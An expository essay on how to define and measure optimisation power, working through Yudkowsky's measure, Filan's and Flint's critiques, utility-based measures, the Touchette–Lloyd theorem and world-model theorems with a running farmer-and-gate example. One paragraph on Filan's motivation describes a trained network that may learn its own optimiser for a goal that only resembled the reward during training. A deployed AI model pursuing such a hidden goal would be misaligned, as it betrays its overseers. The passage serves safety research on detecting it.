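The economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. For example, a landowner who wants the field watered could hire the farmer to set the gate and get the same 1.07 bits without knowing anything about rivers.

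Yudkowsky distinguishes optimisation power from intelligence. Optimisation power is the ability to shape the world, whatever its source. A person who loses their limbs becomes less powerful but not less intelligent. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires an agent to use its resources well and succeed at many kinds of task. For example, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure.

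The measure also doesn't explicitly count the time and computation that an optimiser uses. One commenter pointed out that if these don't count, the best algorithm is usually to try everything. Someone replied in *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 discussion, that Yudkowsky's measure already counts them implicitly. For example, a farmer who is still comparing plans at nightfall hasn't moved the gate, so the score reflects whatever happened to the field in the meantime.

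That reply covers delays, but not resources that an optimiser wastes without harming the result. Two farmers who both open the gate halfway in time get the same score, even if one needed a supercomputer to decide. Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, makes the same observation about two agents that have equal optimisation power but use different amounts of computation, and follows Yudkowsky in describing intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used.

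Hanson thought this division made little sense. He proposed using the production function from economics, which describes how output on a task depends on each input, to see how much output changes when a single input changes. Yudkowsky replied that this also means dividing output by resources, only in small increments. It also requires knowing the relative value of different inputs, such as memory and processing time, which an outside observer of a mind may not know.

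He admitted, however, that his own division was "handwaving". Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion calculations, but they are probably not equally well designed. Random guessing would take about a trillion guesses to hit a 40-bit target and about a trillion trillion to hit an 80-bit one, so the second mind has done far more with only twice the computation.

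Yudkowsky says he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This would still place human engineers above natural selection, because he expects that engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10<sup>44</sup> experiments would produce much better designs than biology has.

### Choosing the default

An equal chance for each gate position is only one reasonable default, and others give different scores:

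| Default | Half open | Shut | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each position equally likely | 1.07 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Gatekeeper who leaves it shut nine days in ten | 1.51 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Gate stays shut | 1.63 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The half-open gate scores more when the default is a shut gate, because a watered field is then rarer. In the last row, the shut gate and the fully open gate tie, although one usually leaves the field dry and the other usually floods it. If the gate stays shut by default, the field never floods, so a dry field is the worst default outcome and is worth 0 bits. A flood is worse still, but it is also worth 0 bits because the measure can't go below zero. The measure therefore doesn't penalise an optimiser for making things worse than they could have been without it.

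People often choose a default without noticing. Yudkowsky suggests that when we judge a solution, we tend to ignore any part we could have found without effort, even if a chimpanzee could never have found it. Our default then includes ordinary human intelligence. He thinks this is one reason people say that AI has made no progress, because they give machines credit only for surpassing the solutions people find obvious.

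Several commenters under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* worried that the measure depends on the observer's knowledge. If optimisation is surprising success, they argued, a programmer who knows exactly where an algorithm will end up shouldn't count it as an optimiser. A defender of the measure replied that the surprise is calculated as if there were no optimiser, whatever you actually believe. If you know the farmer well, you'll expect the field to be watered, but the chance of that with a random gate setting is still 0.37. He also distinguished defining optimisation from measuring it, and said that bits describe how far a system moves up its ordering, as length describes the size of an object.

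This reply works if we know what would happen without the optimiser. For the gate, we can remove the farmer and leave the river as it is. Choosing a default is harder in general. Another commenter noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and that a good default would reflect this. But choosing the default then requires knowing what makes a task easy or hard, which is close to what we wanted to measure. Yudkowsky doesn't expect anyone to calculate exact values for most real problems. He compares the measure to exact Bayesian updating, another ideal that practical methods can only approximate.

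### Bottle caps and livers

Yudkowsky's measure compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, criticised definitions of this kind in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018). A cap keeps water in a bottle much more reliably than no cap or a cap with a hole in it. If a system optimises whatever would be lower without it, then the cap is optimising the amount of water in the bottle. Filan thinks this is wrong, because the cap is just a rigid object and the optimiser was whoever designed it. He credits Demski with the example.

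Filan conceded that Yudkowsky can exclude the bottle cap, since "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than "an optimiser". He was uneasy about this, because a program could be an optimiser and still be easy to predict from its code. He therefore gave a second example, his own liver, which is much more complicated than a bottle cap. Without it he would die and stop earning money, and it is hard to think of anything the liver could do instead that would make him richer. But it would be odd to say the liver is optimising his bank balance.

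Filan wanted a better definition to help detect optimisation inside neural networks. A network trained to get high rewards might learn to carry out an optimisation of its own, for a goal that only resembled the reward during training. He wanted to be able to detect this by inspecting the network, without first running it to see what it did. He thought the definition would therefore have to refer to the system's internal workings. In a later review of the post he still held this view, but he knew of no definition that met the requirement.

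Filan later described a problem in the opposite direction in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had imagined people who seem responsible for an action even though they couldn't have done otherwise, and Filan used similar cases to construct optimisers that make no difference. For example, suppose the farmer's sister is ready to open the gate halfway if the farmer doesn't. The farmer still compares the settings and picks the best one, but the field would have been watered just as often without the farmer. If we use the sister's choice as the default, the farmer's score falls from 1.07 to 0.39 bits, the same as the default scores against itself, even though the farmer's calculation hasn't changed.

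### Flint's optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint instead defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from any starting point in a larger set, and that keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way. The larger set is the *basin of attraction*, a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time.

One of Flint's examples of an optimising system is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If you overwrite the guess while the program is running, it will still reach the right answer. A team building a house is similar. If someone removes a wall during the night, the builders will put it back the next day. Flint doesn't count a billiard table or a satellite as an optimising system. Moving one ball while the others are rolling changes where they all stop, and a satellite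 that gets a push stays in its new orbit.

This measure differs from Yudkowsky's because it depends on robustness rather than on how improbable the final state is. Suppose one farmer opens the gate halfway and goes home, while another opens it halfway and stays to watch. If nothing disturbs the gate, both score 1.07 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. If a passer-by knocks it shut at noon, only the second farmer will open it again.

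Flint uses the definition to respond to both of Filan's examples. The bottle cap isn't part of an optimising system because the target states, in which the water is inside the bottle, are the same as the starting states. If a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. A person trying to earn money is part of an optimising system, and the system can't work without the person's liver. But Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is doing the optimising, just as it would be to ask whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

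This answer doesn't solve Filan's practical problem, because a programmer still wouldn't know what to look for inside a network. The definition also doesn't specify how small the target set has to be, and it includes systems as simple as a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. *Defining optimization* notes that most definitions have this consequence, even though people are usually interested in optimisation because it is unusual or impressive. Flint treats this as a matter of degree. A robot whose goal is also to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over a barrier that would have stopped it, so the ball and robot together are more robust than the ball alone.

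The robot also makes the system easier to break, since changing a single bit in its memory could disable it. Some systems, such as this one, divide clearly into a part that optimises and a part it acts on, but others don't. For example, a tree grows back after someone cuts it off at the base of the trunk, but no part of the tree is optimising the rest.

Flint also considers how easily a system can be redirected to a different target, which he calls *retargetability*. A few changes to the robot's memory could make it push the ball to the top of the valley just as persistently. The ball without the robot has nothing comparable to change. You would have to change the genetic code in all of the tree's cells at once to make it grow leaves of a different shape.

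## Measuring optimisation power from a utility function

Yudkowsky's measure ignores how much better one outcome is than another, and sometimes that matters more than how rare the outcome is. *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and calls that AI "not one to fear".

A measure based only on the ordering of outcomes can also give the worse of two actions a higher score. In an example from *Optimisation Measures*, three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that always leads to the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that leads to the best or the worst outcome with equal probability has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

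The simplest alternative is to measure the gain in expected utility. The half-open gate gives the farmer an expected utility of 5 and the default gives 0.33, so the gain is 4.67. But the gain depends on the units of utility, which are arbitrary, and dividing the farmer's utilities by 20 reduces it to 0.23.

Dividing by the default expected utility removes the unit but not the arbitrary zero point. Alex Altair, an agent foundations researcher, tentatively proposed a measure like this in 2012, based on how fast expected utility changes over time. He wanted a constant positive score to mean that expected utility was growing exponentially. If we apply the same idea to the gate, the farmer scores 4.67 / 0.33, or 14. Adding 10 to all the farmer's utilities lowers the score to 0.45.

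### Measuring from the worst outcome

We could fix the zero point by measuring every utility from the worst outcome, which for the farmer is a flood, at −10. The half-open gate is then worth 15 and the default 10.33. Their ratio doesn't depend on the units, and its logarithm is 0.54 bits.

Now suppose the farmer's list of outcomes also includes the collapse of a dam upstream, with a utility of −1,000. No gate setting can cause the collapse, and it has no chance of happening by default. The half-open gate is now worth 1,005 and the default 1,000.33. Almost all of each value comes from avoiding the collapse, so the score falls to 0.007 bits.

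*Optimisation Measures* considers a version closer to Yudkowsky's. This version measures what share of the default expected utility, counted from the worst outcome, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The half-open gate scores 0.35 bits this way. Adding the dam raises the farmer's score to 1.06 bits, and worse disasters bring it closer to 1.07, which is Yudkowsky's value. This happens because the three states of the field are about equally good compared with a collapsed dam, so only their probabilities still matter. The post says an impossible disaster could make this score arbitrarily low too, but that contradicts its own formula. Both versions are flawed because an event with no chance of happening changes the score.

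### Utility as code length

Information theory offers another way to get from utilities to bits. If outcomes follow a probability distribution $q$, the code that is shortest on average uses about $-\log_2 q(x)$ bits for outcome $x$, so likely outcomes get short descriptions. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) showed that maximising expected utility is equivalent to making the world easy to describe in a suitable code.

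Take any utility function on a finite set of outcomes, choose a positive number $c$, and define a target distribution:

$$q(x) = \frac{2^{c\,u(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y 2^{c\,u(y)}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If $p_a$ is the distribution of outcomes under action $a$, the average code length is

$$-\sum_x p_a(x)\log_2 q(x) \;=\; \log_2 Z - c\,EU(a).$$

The first term is the same for every action, so the action with the highest expected utility always has the shortest average code.

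With $c = 0.1$, the farmer's target gives a watered field a probability of 4/7, a dry one 2/7 and a flooded one 1/7. The code lengths are 0.81, 1.81 and 2.81 bits, so every 10 units of utility save one bit. In the post's example, the target gives high probability to worlds that contain a house, so builders shorten the description of the world by turning a pile of timber into a house. The code doesn't have to favour simple things. If someone wants a wall full of cubby-holes, a blank wall would have a longer description than the wall they want.

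We can split the code length into two parts using the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one distribution is from another. For distributions $r$ and $s$ it is

$$KL(r\,\|\,s) = \sum_x r(x)\log_2\frac{r(x)}{s(x)}.$$

This is the average number of bits wasted by using a code suited to $s$ when the outcomes follow $r$. Levine describes it as the average excess surprise of someone who believes $s$ when the truth is $r$. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The order of the distributions matters, since the divergence of the half-open gate's distribution from the default is 0.35 bits, but 0.38 bits in the other direction.

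The average code length is the entropy of the outcome plus the KL divergence of the outcome from the target, $KL(p_a\,\|\,q)$. With the farmer's target, the results in bits are:

| Gate | Code length | Entropy | Divergence from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half open | 1.31 | 1.16 | 0.15 |
| Shut | 1.61 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Random setting | 1.77 | 1.58 | 0.19 |
| Fully open | 2.41 | 0.72 | 1.69 |

In the table, a shut gate has a shorter code than a random setting because its outcome is more predictable, even though the random setting matches the target much better. So the agent isn't quite trying to make the world match the target. If the farmer could guarantee a watered field, the code length would be 0.81 bits, whereas matching the target exactly would give 1.38 bits.

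The matching interpretation works when every action leaves the same amount of entropy. johnswentworth shows how to arrange this by adding variables to the description of the world. For example, we can include which of the four river levels occurs as well as the state of the field. The level and the gate setting together determine the field's state, so the entropy is 1.57 bits for all three settings. If the target treats the four levels as equally likely, the divergences become 1.74 for half open, 2.04 for shut and 2.84 for fully open, which is the farmer's order of preference.

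The construction can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes. If an agent values every extra paperclip equally and the number of paperclips has no limit, then $Z$ is infinite and there is no target distribution. In a comment, johnswentworth says that we can still compare code lengths, since each additional paperclip saves the same number of bits.

### Why the bits still depend on the units

The number $c$ is arbitrary. With $c = 0.1$, the half-open gate saves 0.47 bits compared with the default. With $c = 1$, it saves 4.67 bits, although the farmer's preferences and the field are the same. The saving is the gain in expected utility multiplied by $c$, so multiplying the utilities by 10 has the same effect as multiplying $c$ by 10.

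In a comment under the post, localdeity described an agent that dislikes a quarter of all possible states and likes the rest equally. If there are 2<sup>100</sup> states, it takes 100 bits to specify any state and 99.58 bits to specify one the agent likes, so satisfying the agent barely compresses the world. johnswentworth replied that this is a good feature, because such an agent has a large target that is easy to hit.

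But the 99.58 figure assumes a code that has no descriptions for the disliked states. If the code comes from a utility function that assigns 1 to liked states and 0 to disliked states, moving from a random state to a liked one saves $c/4$ bits on average. This saving can be any positive number, so it doesn't measure the target's size.

### Goal distributions in active inference

Active inference also represents goals as probabilities. Levine notes that this loses no generality, since any bounded utility function on observations equals the logarithm of some goal distribution $g$ plus a constant. The post on description length includes the speculation that Karl Friston, the neuroscientist behind active inference, had probably already had the same idea, and a commenter confirmed that Friston often builds preferences by writing down a utility function and exponentiating it. The main difference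 is that $g$ covers what the agent observes, while the farmer's target covers what happens to the field.

In active inference, however, the scale affects behaviour because it sets the weight of the goal relative to the bonus for informative observations. This bonus is a mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. If we construct $g$ with $c = 0.1$, the farmer gives up as much as 10 units of utility for one bit of information, but with $c = 0.2$, the farmer gives up at most 5. Two goal distributions that represent the same von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences can therefore lead to different choices.

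The bonus and the goal distribution also answer a standard objection to theories of this kind, which is that an agent that only wanted to avoid surprises would sit in a dark, quiet room, where it could predict everything. If $g$ gives high probability to food and company, the dark room is surprising because it contains neither.

### Six conditions and what they leave

Instead of trying out formulas, *Optimisation Measures* starts with six conditions that a utility-based measure should meet:

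- The score changes continuously with the default probabilities, the action's probabilities and the utilities.
- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
- Adding the same number to all utilities doesn't change the score.
- An action with the same expected utility as the default scores zero.
- An action with higher expected utility always gets a higher score.
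- If the agent chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, the score is the average of their scores, and similarly for other odds.

The last condition, *convex-linearity*, means that we can score each outcome and then average the scores, as Yudkowsky's measure does. The post also has an informal seventh condition, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". A measure is interesting if it might lead to insights that would be hard to reach by thinking about utility directly.

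The first six conditions leave very little room. By convex-linearity, an action's score is the average of some function $v$ over its outcomes. Since higher expected utility always means a higher score, averaging $v$ must rank all gambles in the same order as averaging $u$. But a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is unique apart from its unit and zero point, so $v$ must be $u$ in different units. The default has to score zero, which fixes the zero point and leaves

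$$OP(a) = k\,\big(EU(a) - EU(\text{default})\big),$$

where $k$ is positive and can depend on the default and the utility function but not on the action. To cancel out changes of unit, $k$ must halve whenever the utilities double.

For example, we could divide by the gap between the best and worst utilities, which gives the half-open gate 0.23. The post's example divides by the gap between two fixed outcomes, but this works only for agents who rank those outcomes in the same order. If we divide by the utility of a watered field minus that of a dry one, the brick-dryer gets −0.5 for his best setting. We also have to leave out agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. Shrinking the units brings any utility function as close to total indifference as we like without changing the score, so the score can't fall continuously to zero as the utilities approach indifference.

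The result shows that any measure that scores outcomes one at a time and always agrees with expected utility is only a rescaled expected utility. It doesn't rule out an interesting choice of $k$, and the post calls its result only "moderately strong evidence" that no measure meets all seven conditions. The result also doesn't apply to measures that give up one of the six conditions.

A commenter questioned the two conditions that tie the score to expected utility. Someone who wants money could get a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, the conditions require it to score higher, although the robbery may be harder to pull off. The reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimisation. I think the two kinds of measure differ here because the difficulty of a result and its value to the agent are separate quantities.

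### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Garrabrant proposed a measure that gives up convex-linearity. It starts with a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, regardless of anyone's goals. The score is the smallest disturbance of the default that would achieve at least the same expected utility. Using KL divergence, with $p$ for the default, it is

$$OP(a) = \min_{p'\,:\,EU(p')\,\ge\,EU(a)} KL(p\,\|\,p').$$

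The half-open gate changes the default by 0.38 bits. Probabilities of 0.210 for dry, 0.645 for watered and 0.145 for flooded would give the same expected utility of 5, but are only 0.26 bits from the default. The score is 0.26 bits, and the other 0.12 bits are wasted motion. No available gate setting produces these probabilities, but they count because the minimum is over all distributions, not just the ones the farmer can bring about.

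If an action lowers expected utility, its score is negative. The size is the smallest disturbance that would bring expected utility back to the default level. The three settings score:

| Gate | Flood worth −10 | Flood worth −30 |
|---|---|---|
| Half open | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Shut | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Fully open | −0.31 | −0.46 |

When floods get worse, the shut gate's score rises above the half-open gate's, as it should. The scores don't depend on the farmer's units, because the formula uses utilities only to check which distributions are at least as good. Adding the impossible dam collapse doesn't change them either.

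The direction of the divergence matters most for extreme results. In the direction the post uses, guaranteeing a watered field would score infinitely many bits, because it rules out outcomes that were possible by default. In the other direction, the guarantee would score 1.45 bits, the same as on Yudkowsky's measure. The half-open gate would score 0.24 out of a disturbance of 0.35.

Garrabrant's measure also depends on what else the agent cares about. Suppose the farmer has a second, identical field and values both equally, but a stranger sets the second field's gate at random. If the farmer opens the first gate halfway as before, the score for both fields together is only 0.11 bits, because a small improvement to each field would have achieved the same total with less disturbance.

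Shannon required the information from independent events to add up. *Optimisation Measures* suggests looking for a similar rule for optimisation but doesn't develop one. The two-field example suggests that Garrabrant's measure would fail the most obvious version of such a rule.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, which measures how goal-directed an agent is rather than how far it has moved the outcome from a default. The paper also gives algorithms for computing the measure, which adapts a method from inverse reinforcement learning, the field that tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Researchers can apply it with a known utility function, or with a class of candidates when they don't know what the agent wants.

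### Whether an ordering is enough

Altair later argued instead that optimisation needs only an ordering. In his draft *Introduction to optimization*, some states are better than others, but there is no fact about how much better. *Order-theoretic optimization* defends this approach as more general, since a theorem that assumes only an ordering makes fewer assumptions about the system and so is more likely to hold for real ones.

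*Some problems with ordinal optimization frame*, a 2024 response, argues that an ordering isn't enough to compare optimisers. Even without uncertainty, we need to choose when to judge the result. We can pick out the worst, median or best of the states that a system passes through, but we can't average them, because positions in an ordering aren't quantities. One reply in the post's footnotes is to judge only the final state, which can include the agent's memories if the agent cares about the past.

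Uncertainty causes a more serious problem. Suppose one agent gets the best or the third-best outcome with equal probability, while another gets the second-best 99% of the time and the fourth-best otherwise. The ordering doesn't determine which is the better optimiser. Altair's measures can give an answer by converting positions in the ordering into bits, using a reference distribution as Yudkowsky does. If there are four outcomes and all are equally likely by default, the first agent scores 1.21 bits and the second scores 0.99. But if the default probabilities are 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, from best to worst, the second agent still scores 0.99 and the first scores only 0.74.

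The conversion in effect gives each outcome a utility based on how rare it is by default. The post concludes that measuring optimisation under uncertainty requires numerical values anyway, so the ordinal definition is of doubtful use. This is a good objection to using an ordering to compare optimisers, but it doesn't count against using one to define optimisation.

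## How much steering depends on information and a world model

So far, the farmer has set the gate in the morning without looking at the river, and the best expected utility has been 5. The fully open gate waters the field when the river is at its lowest level, the half-open gate at the middle two levels, and the shut gate at the highest. A farmer who can see the river level can choose the right setting and water the field every day, which raises the expected utility to 10.

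The other two neighbours gain nothing from looking. Whatever the river level, the brick-dryer can't do better than shutting the gate, and the duck-keeper can't do better than opening it fully, so each still gets 8. What an agent wants therefore partly determines how much its steering depends on information.

The farmer needs information about the state of the world, such as how high the river is today. The farmer also needs a world model to know what each gate setting does at each river level. Different theorems deal with these two kinds of knowledge.

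### Mutual information

*Mutual information*, which active inference uses to reward informative observations, is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes it. If $X$ is the initial state of the world and $A$ is the agent's action, it is

$$I(X;A) = H(X) - H(X \mid A),$$

where $H(X)$ is the entropy of the state and $H(X \mid A)$ is the average entropy that remains once you know the action. It is zero exactly when the two are independent.

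The four river levels have probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.57 bits. Suppose you can see the gate but not the river. If the farmer has shut the gate or opened it fully, you know the level exactly. If the gate is half open, the river is at one of the two middle levels, and 0.59 bits of uncertainty remain. The gate is half open on 70% of days, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.41 bits, and the mutual information between the gate and the river is 1.16 bits.

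A high score doesn't mean the agent uses its information well. A farmer who confuses the settings for the highest and lowest levels has the same 1.16 bits, but floods the field when the river is high and leaves it dry when the river is low. The expected utility falls to 5, which the farmer could have achieved without looking at the river.

### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit on how much an agent can achieve with a given amount of information. They measured achievement by how much entropy the agent removes, because an agent that brings a system reliably into one state has removed the uncertainty about where it will end up. If $X'$ is the final state, the reduction is $\Delta H = H(X) - H(X')$, and the theorem is

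$$\Delta H \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X;A).$$

The term $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the largest reduction any agent could achieve with actions that don't depend on the state. Each bit of information can therefore add at most one bit to the reduction the best blind agent could achieve. Engineers call blind control open-loop and control that responds to the state closed-loop.

For example, suppose a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the agent wants it to be 0. The agent can flip the bit or leave it alone. If the agent can't see the bit, neither choice helps, since a flipped random bit is still random. The blind term is zero, so removing the whole bit of entropy requires one bit of information. An agent that sees the bit and flips it only when it is 1 reaches this limit. If its sensor is right only 90% of the time, the agent has 0.53 bits of information, and the final bit is 0 with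 probability 0.9. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, which is again the largest reduction the theorem allows.

Now suppose the agent can overwrite the bit with a 0. It can do this without looking, so its action has no mutual information with the initial state, yet the final entropy is zero. The blind term is now 1 bit and accounts for the whole reduction.

The two cases differ because flipping keeps the two states distinct, while overwriting sends both to the same state. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, call overwriting actions *many-to-one*, and they also consider noisy actions, which can send one state to several. The bit that overwriting removes from the system must end up elsewhere, as with the switch and the photon.

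Some systems become less predictable whatever the agent does. Touchette and Lloyd's example is the logistic map, a short formula that produces chaotic motion when it is applied repeatedly. If every available adjustment doubles the range of possible positions at each step, uncertainty about the position grows by one bit per step under even the best controller that can't observe the system. To stop that growth, a controller has to gain at least one bit of information per step by observing.

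### Why the theorem holds

*Proof Explained*, a post about the theorem, goes through the proof step by step. The main idea is to consider only the occasions on which the agent takes one particular action. On those occasions, it behaves exactly like a blind agent that always takes that action. The starting states have a different distribution, because the agent chose the action in response to them, but the reduction still can't be larger than the best blind reduction. Averaging over all the actions gives

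$$H(X \mid A) - H(X' \mid A) \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}}.$$

Adding $H(X) - H(X \mid A)$ to both sides puts the mutual information on the right. The left side becomes $H(X) - H(X' \mid A)$. Knowing the action can't raise the average entropy of the final state, so the left side is at least as large as the actual reduction, and the theorem follows.

The argument works only if the blind term covers every possible starting distribution, including ones that never occur. This makes the theorem true in general but often weak. In one of the post's examples, a random string of five bits becomes 00000 if the agent guesses it correctly and otherwise stays the same. The best blind reduction is 1 bit, when the string is equally likely to be 00000 or the string the blind agent always guesses.

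An agent that sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the fifth lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. According to the theorem, it must have at least 1.17 bits of information about the string, and it actually has 4. We can get a better estimate by testing the agent only on strings that end in 1. It then guesses correctly every time and removes all 4 bits of entropy, which implies at least 3 bits of information. If a wrong guess scrambles the string instead of leaving it alone, a blind agent can't reduce the entropy at all, and the same test gives the correct answer of 4.

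### From low entropy to a goal

A more serious weakness is that entropy doesn't depend on what the agent wants. The farmer who watches the river reduces entropy by 1.57 bits, because the river level is uncertain but the field is certain to be watered. But a shut gate leaves the field dry at any of the three lower levels. If those levels were equally likely, an agent that never looked at the river could remove 1.58 bits by leaving the gate shut, so the theorem doesn't even imply that the farmer looked.

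A similar theorem replaces low entropy with a goal distribution over outcomes. For each initial state, we take the KL divergence of the goal distribution from the outcomes that a policy $\pi$ produces, and then average over the initial states to get $D(\pi)$. If the goal is a single outcome, this is the average surprise, in bits, at getting that outcome. The theorem is

$$D_{\text{blind}} - D(\pi) \le I(X;A) + C\sqrt{D(\pi)},$$

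where $D_{\text{blind}}$ is the lowest value that a blind policy can achieve from the actual starting distribution, and $C$ is a number that depends only on that distribution.

Suppose the goal is a watered field. A blind policy that always opens the gate halfway has an infinite score, because it can never water the field when the river is at its lowest level. The blind policy with the lowest score, 1.14 bits, opens the gate halfway 69% of the time, shuts it 20% of the time and opens it fully 11% of the time. The farmer who watches the river has a score of zero, so the correction term is zero and the farmer must have at least 1.14 bits of information about the river, slightly less than the 1.16 bits the farmer has.

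When the policy reaches its goal exactly, the proof is short. It compares the real agent with a blind agent that takes each action as often as the real agent does overall, but regardless of the state. The outcomes of the two agents can't diverge by more than their actions do, and the average divergence between their actions is the mutual information between state and action.

The correction term is necessary for imperfect agents. The agent with the 90% sensor and a bit to flip scores 0.15 bits, while the best blind policy, which flips at random, scores 1 bit. The gap of 0.85 bits is larger than the 0.53 bits of information the agent has.

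### A ten-bit password and a thousand bits

Passwords seem to contradict the rule that one bit of information gives at most one bit of control. Suppose a computer holds 1,000 random bits and a random ten-bit password. Entering the right password sets all 1,000 bits to zero, and entering a wrong one does nothing. An agent that can't see the password has one chance in 1,024 of guessing it, so it removes about 1 bit of entropy on average. An agent that has seen the password removes 1,000 bits, so ten bits of observation let it remove about 999 more.

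The theorem still holds, because its blind term covers every starting distribution, including one where the password is always the same. There, a blind agent that always enters that password removes all 1,000 bits, so the blind term is 1,000, and the agent that reads the password doesn't exceed it. The rule of one bit for one bit applies to the best that blind agents could do under any starting distribution, which may be far more than they could do under the actual one.

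The version with a goal is more informative here. If the goal is for all 1,000 bits to be zero, the best blind policy is to guess passwords at random, which scores almost exactly 10 bits. An agent that always succeeds must therefore have about 10 bits of information, which is the length of the password.

Passwords work because someone has already built a machine that can erase the bits, so the agent provides only the information needed to start it, much as the farmer moves a gate and the river does the rest. If every available action sent different starting states of the whole system to different end states, as flipping does, the blind term would be zero and removing 1,000 bits would take 1,000 bits of information.

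### The rewired thermostat

A thermostat has information about the temperature of the room, since it turns the heating on when the room is cold. Levine imagines connecting it to an air conditioner instead. Whenever the temperature drops, the thermostat now turns on the cooling, and the room gets even colder. It still responds to each temperature in the same way, so at any given moment its action carries as much information about the room as before. But that response suits a heater, and the thermostat can't detect that the heater has been replaced.

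The Touchette–Lloyd theorem concerns only information about the state. *Proof Explained* lists as an open problem whether a similar theorem could show that a policy models how the environment responds to its actions.

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the *good regulator theorem* in 1970. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment must have a deterministic policy, meaning one that doesn't choose at random. Conant and Ashby then interpret the policy as a model, with the action for each state representing that state. According to the 2025 paper, this is much weaker than what the theorem is often taken to prove, which is that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system.

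But a deterministic policy can take the same action in every state. The agent that always overwrites the bit with a 0 leaves it with no entropy and never chooses at random, so its policy would count as a model of the bit, even though it acts the same way whether the bit was 0 or 1. The objection by Richens and colleagues seems decisive against using the theorem as evidence that successful agents predict anything.

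Researchers mean different things by "world model", which is part of the difficulty. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the concept "remains loosely defined" and covers both learned simulators and models that generate future observations and actions together. Richens and colleagues define a world model narrowly, as an approximation, with limited error, of the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. The farmer's table is close to a world model in this narrow sense.

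### Agents that cope with interventions

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent more adaptable than the thermostat needs a model. In Levine's account, the theorem concerns an agent whose utility function we know and whose environment consists of variables that affect one another. We test the agent by intervening on these variables, for example by fixing one at a value, or by hiding some of the agent's observations. We tell the agent about each intervention before it acts. Its *regret* is the expected utility of the best policy for the altered environment minus that of the agent's own policy.

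If the agent's regret is never more than $\delta$, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The model's error grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. If the regret is always zero, the choices determine exactly which variables influence which, and with what probabilities. The theorem applies to almost all environments of the kind it describes, except for coincidences such as two influences that cancel exactly. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the variables that affect its utility, so it doesn't cover long chains of consequences.

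To extract the model, we find the points at which the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose an engineer upstream forces the river to its highest level with probability $\alpha$, leaves it alone otherwise, and tells the farmer the value of $\alpha$. The farmer has to set the gate without seeing the river. The half-open gate has an expected utility of $5(1-\alpha) - 10\alpha$, and the shut gate has $2(1-\alpha) + 10\alpha$. These are equal when $\alpha = 3/23$, or about 0.13, so the farmer half-opens the gate when $\alpha$ is below this value and shuts it when $\alpha$ is above.

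An observer who knows the farmer's utilities and what the gate does at each level can infer from the 0.13 that ten times the probability of the two middle levels, minus twenty times the probability of the highest, is 3. The farmer's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 satisfy this equation, but so do others. Each further intervention gives another equation, and together they determine the probabilities.

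A thermostat fails this kind of test when we replace its heater with a different device. An agent that knew which device was connected, and kept the room warm with either one, would have to respond differently to the same temperature depending on the device.

### Agents that achieve many goals

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues covers an agent whose goals vary while its environment stays fixed. They asked whether an agent could become generally capable without a world model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour needs only a continuous loop of perceiving and acting. Many AI systems have since learned a wide range of tasks without an explicit component for predicting the results of their actions.

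The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions. Every state must be reachable from every other. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. It receives a goal, such as reaching a certain state next or eventually, or completing a sequence of such sub-goals in order. A goal can also include several alternative sequences, in which case completing any one of them is enough. Its *depth* $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

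Suppose that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

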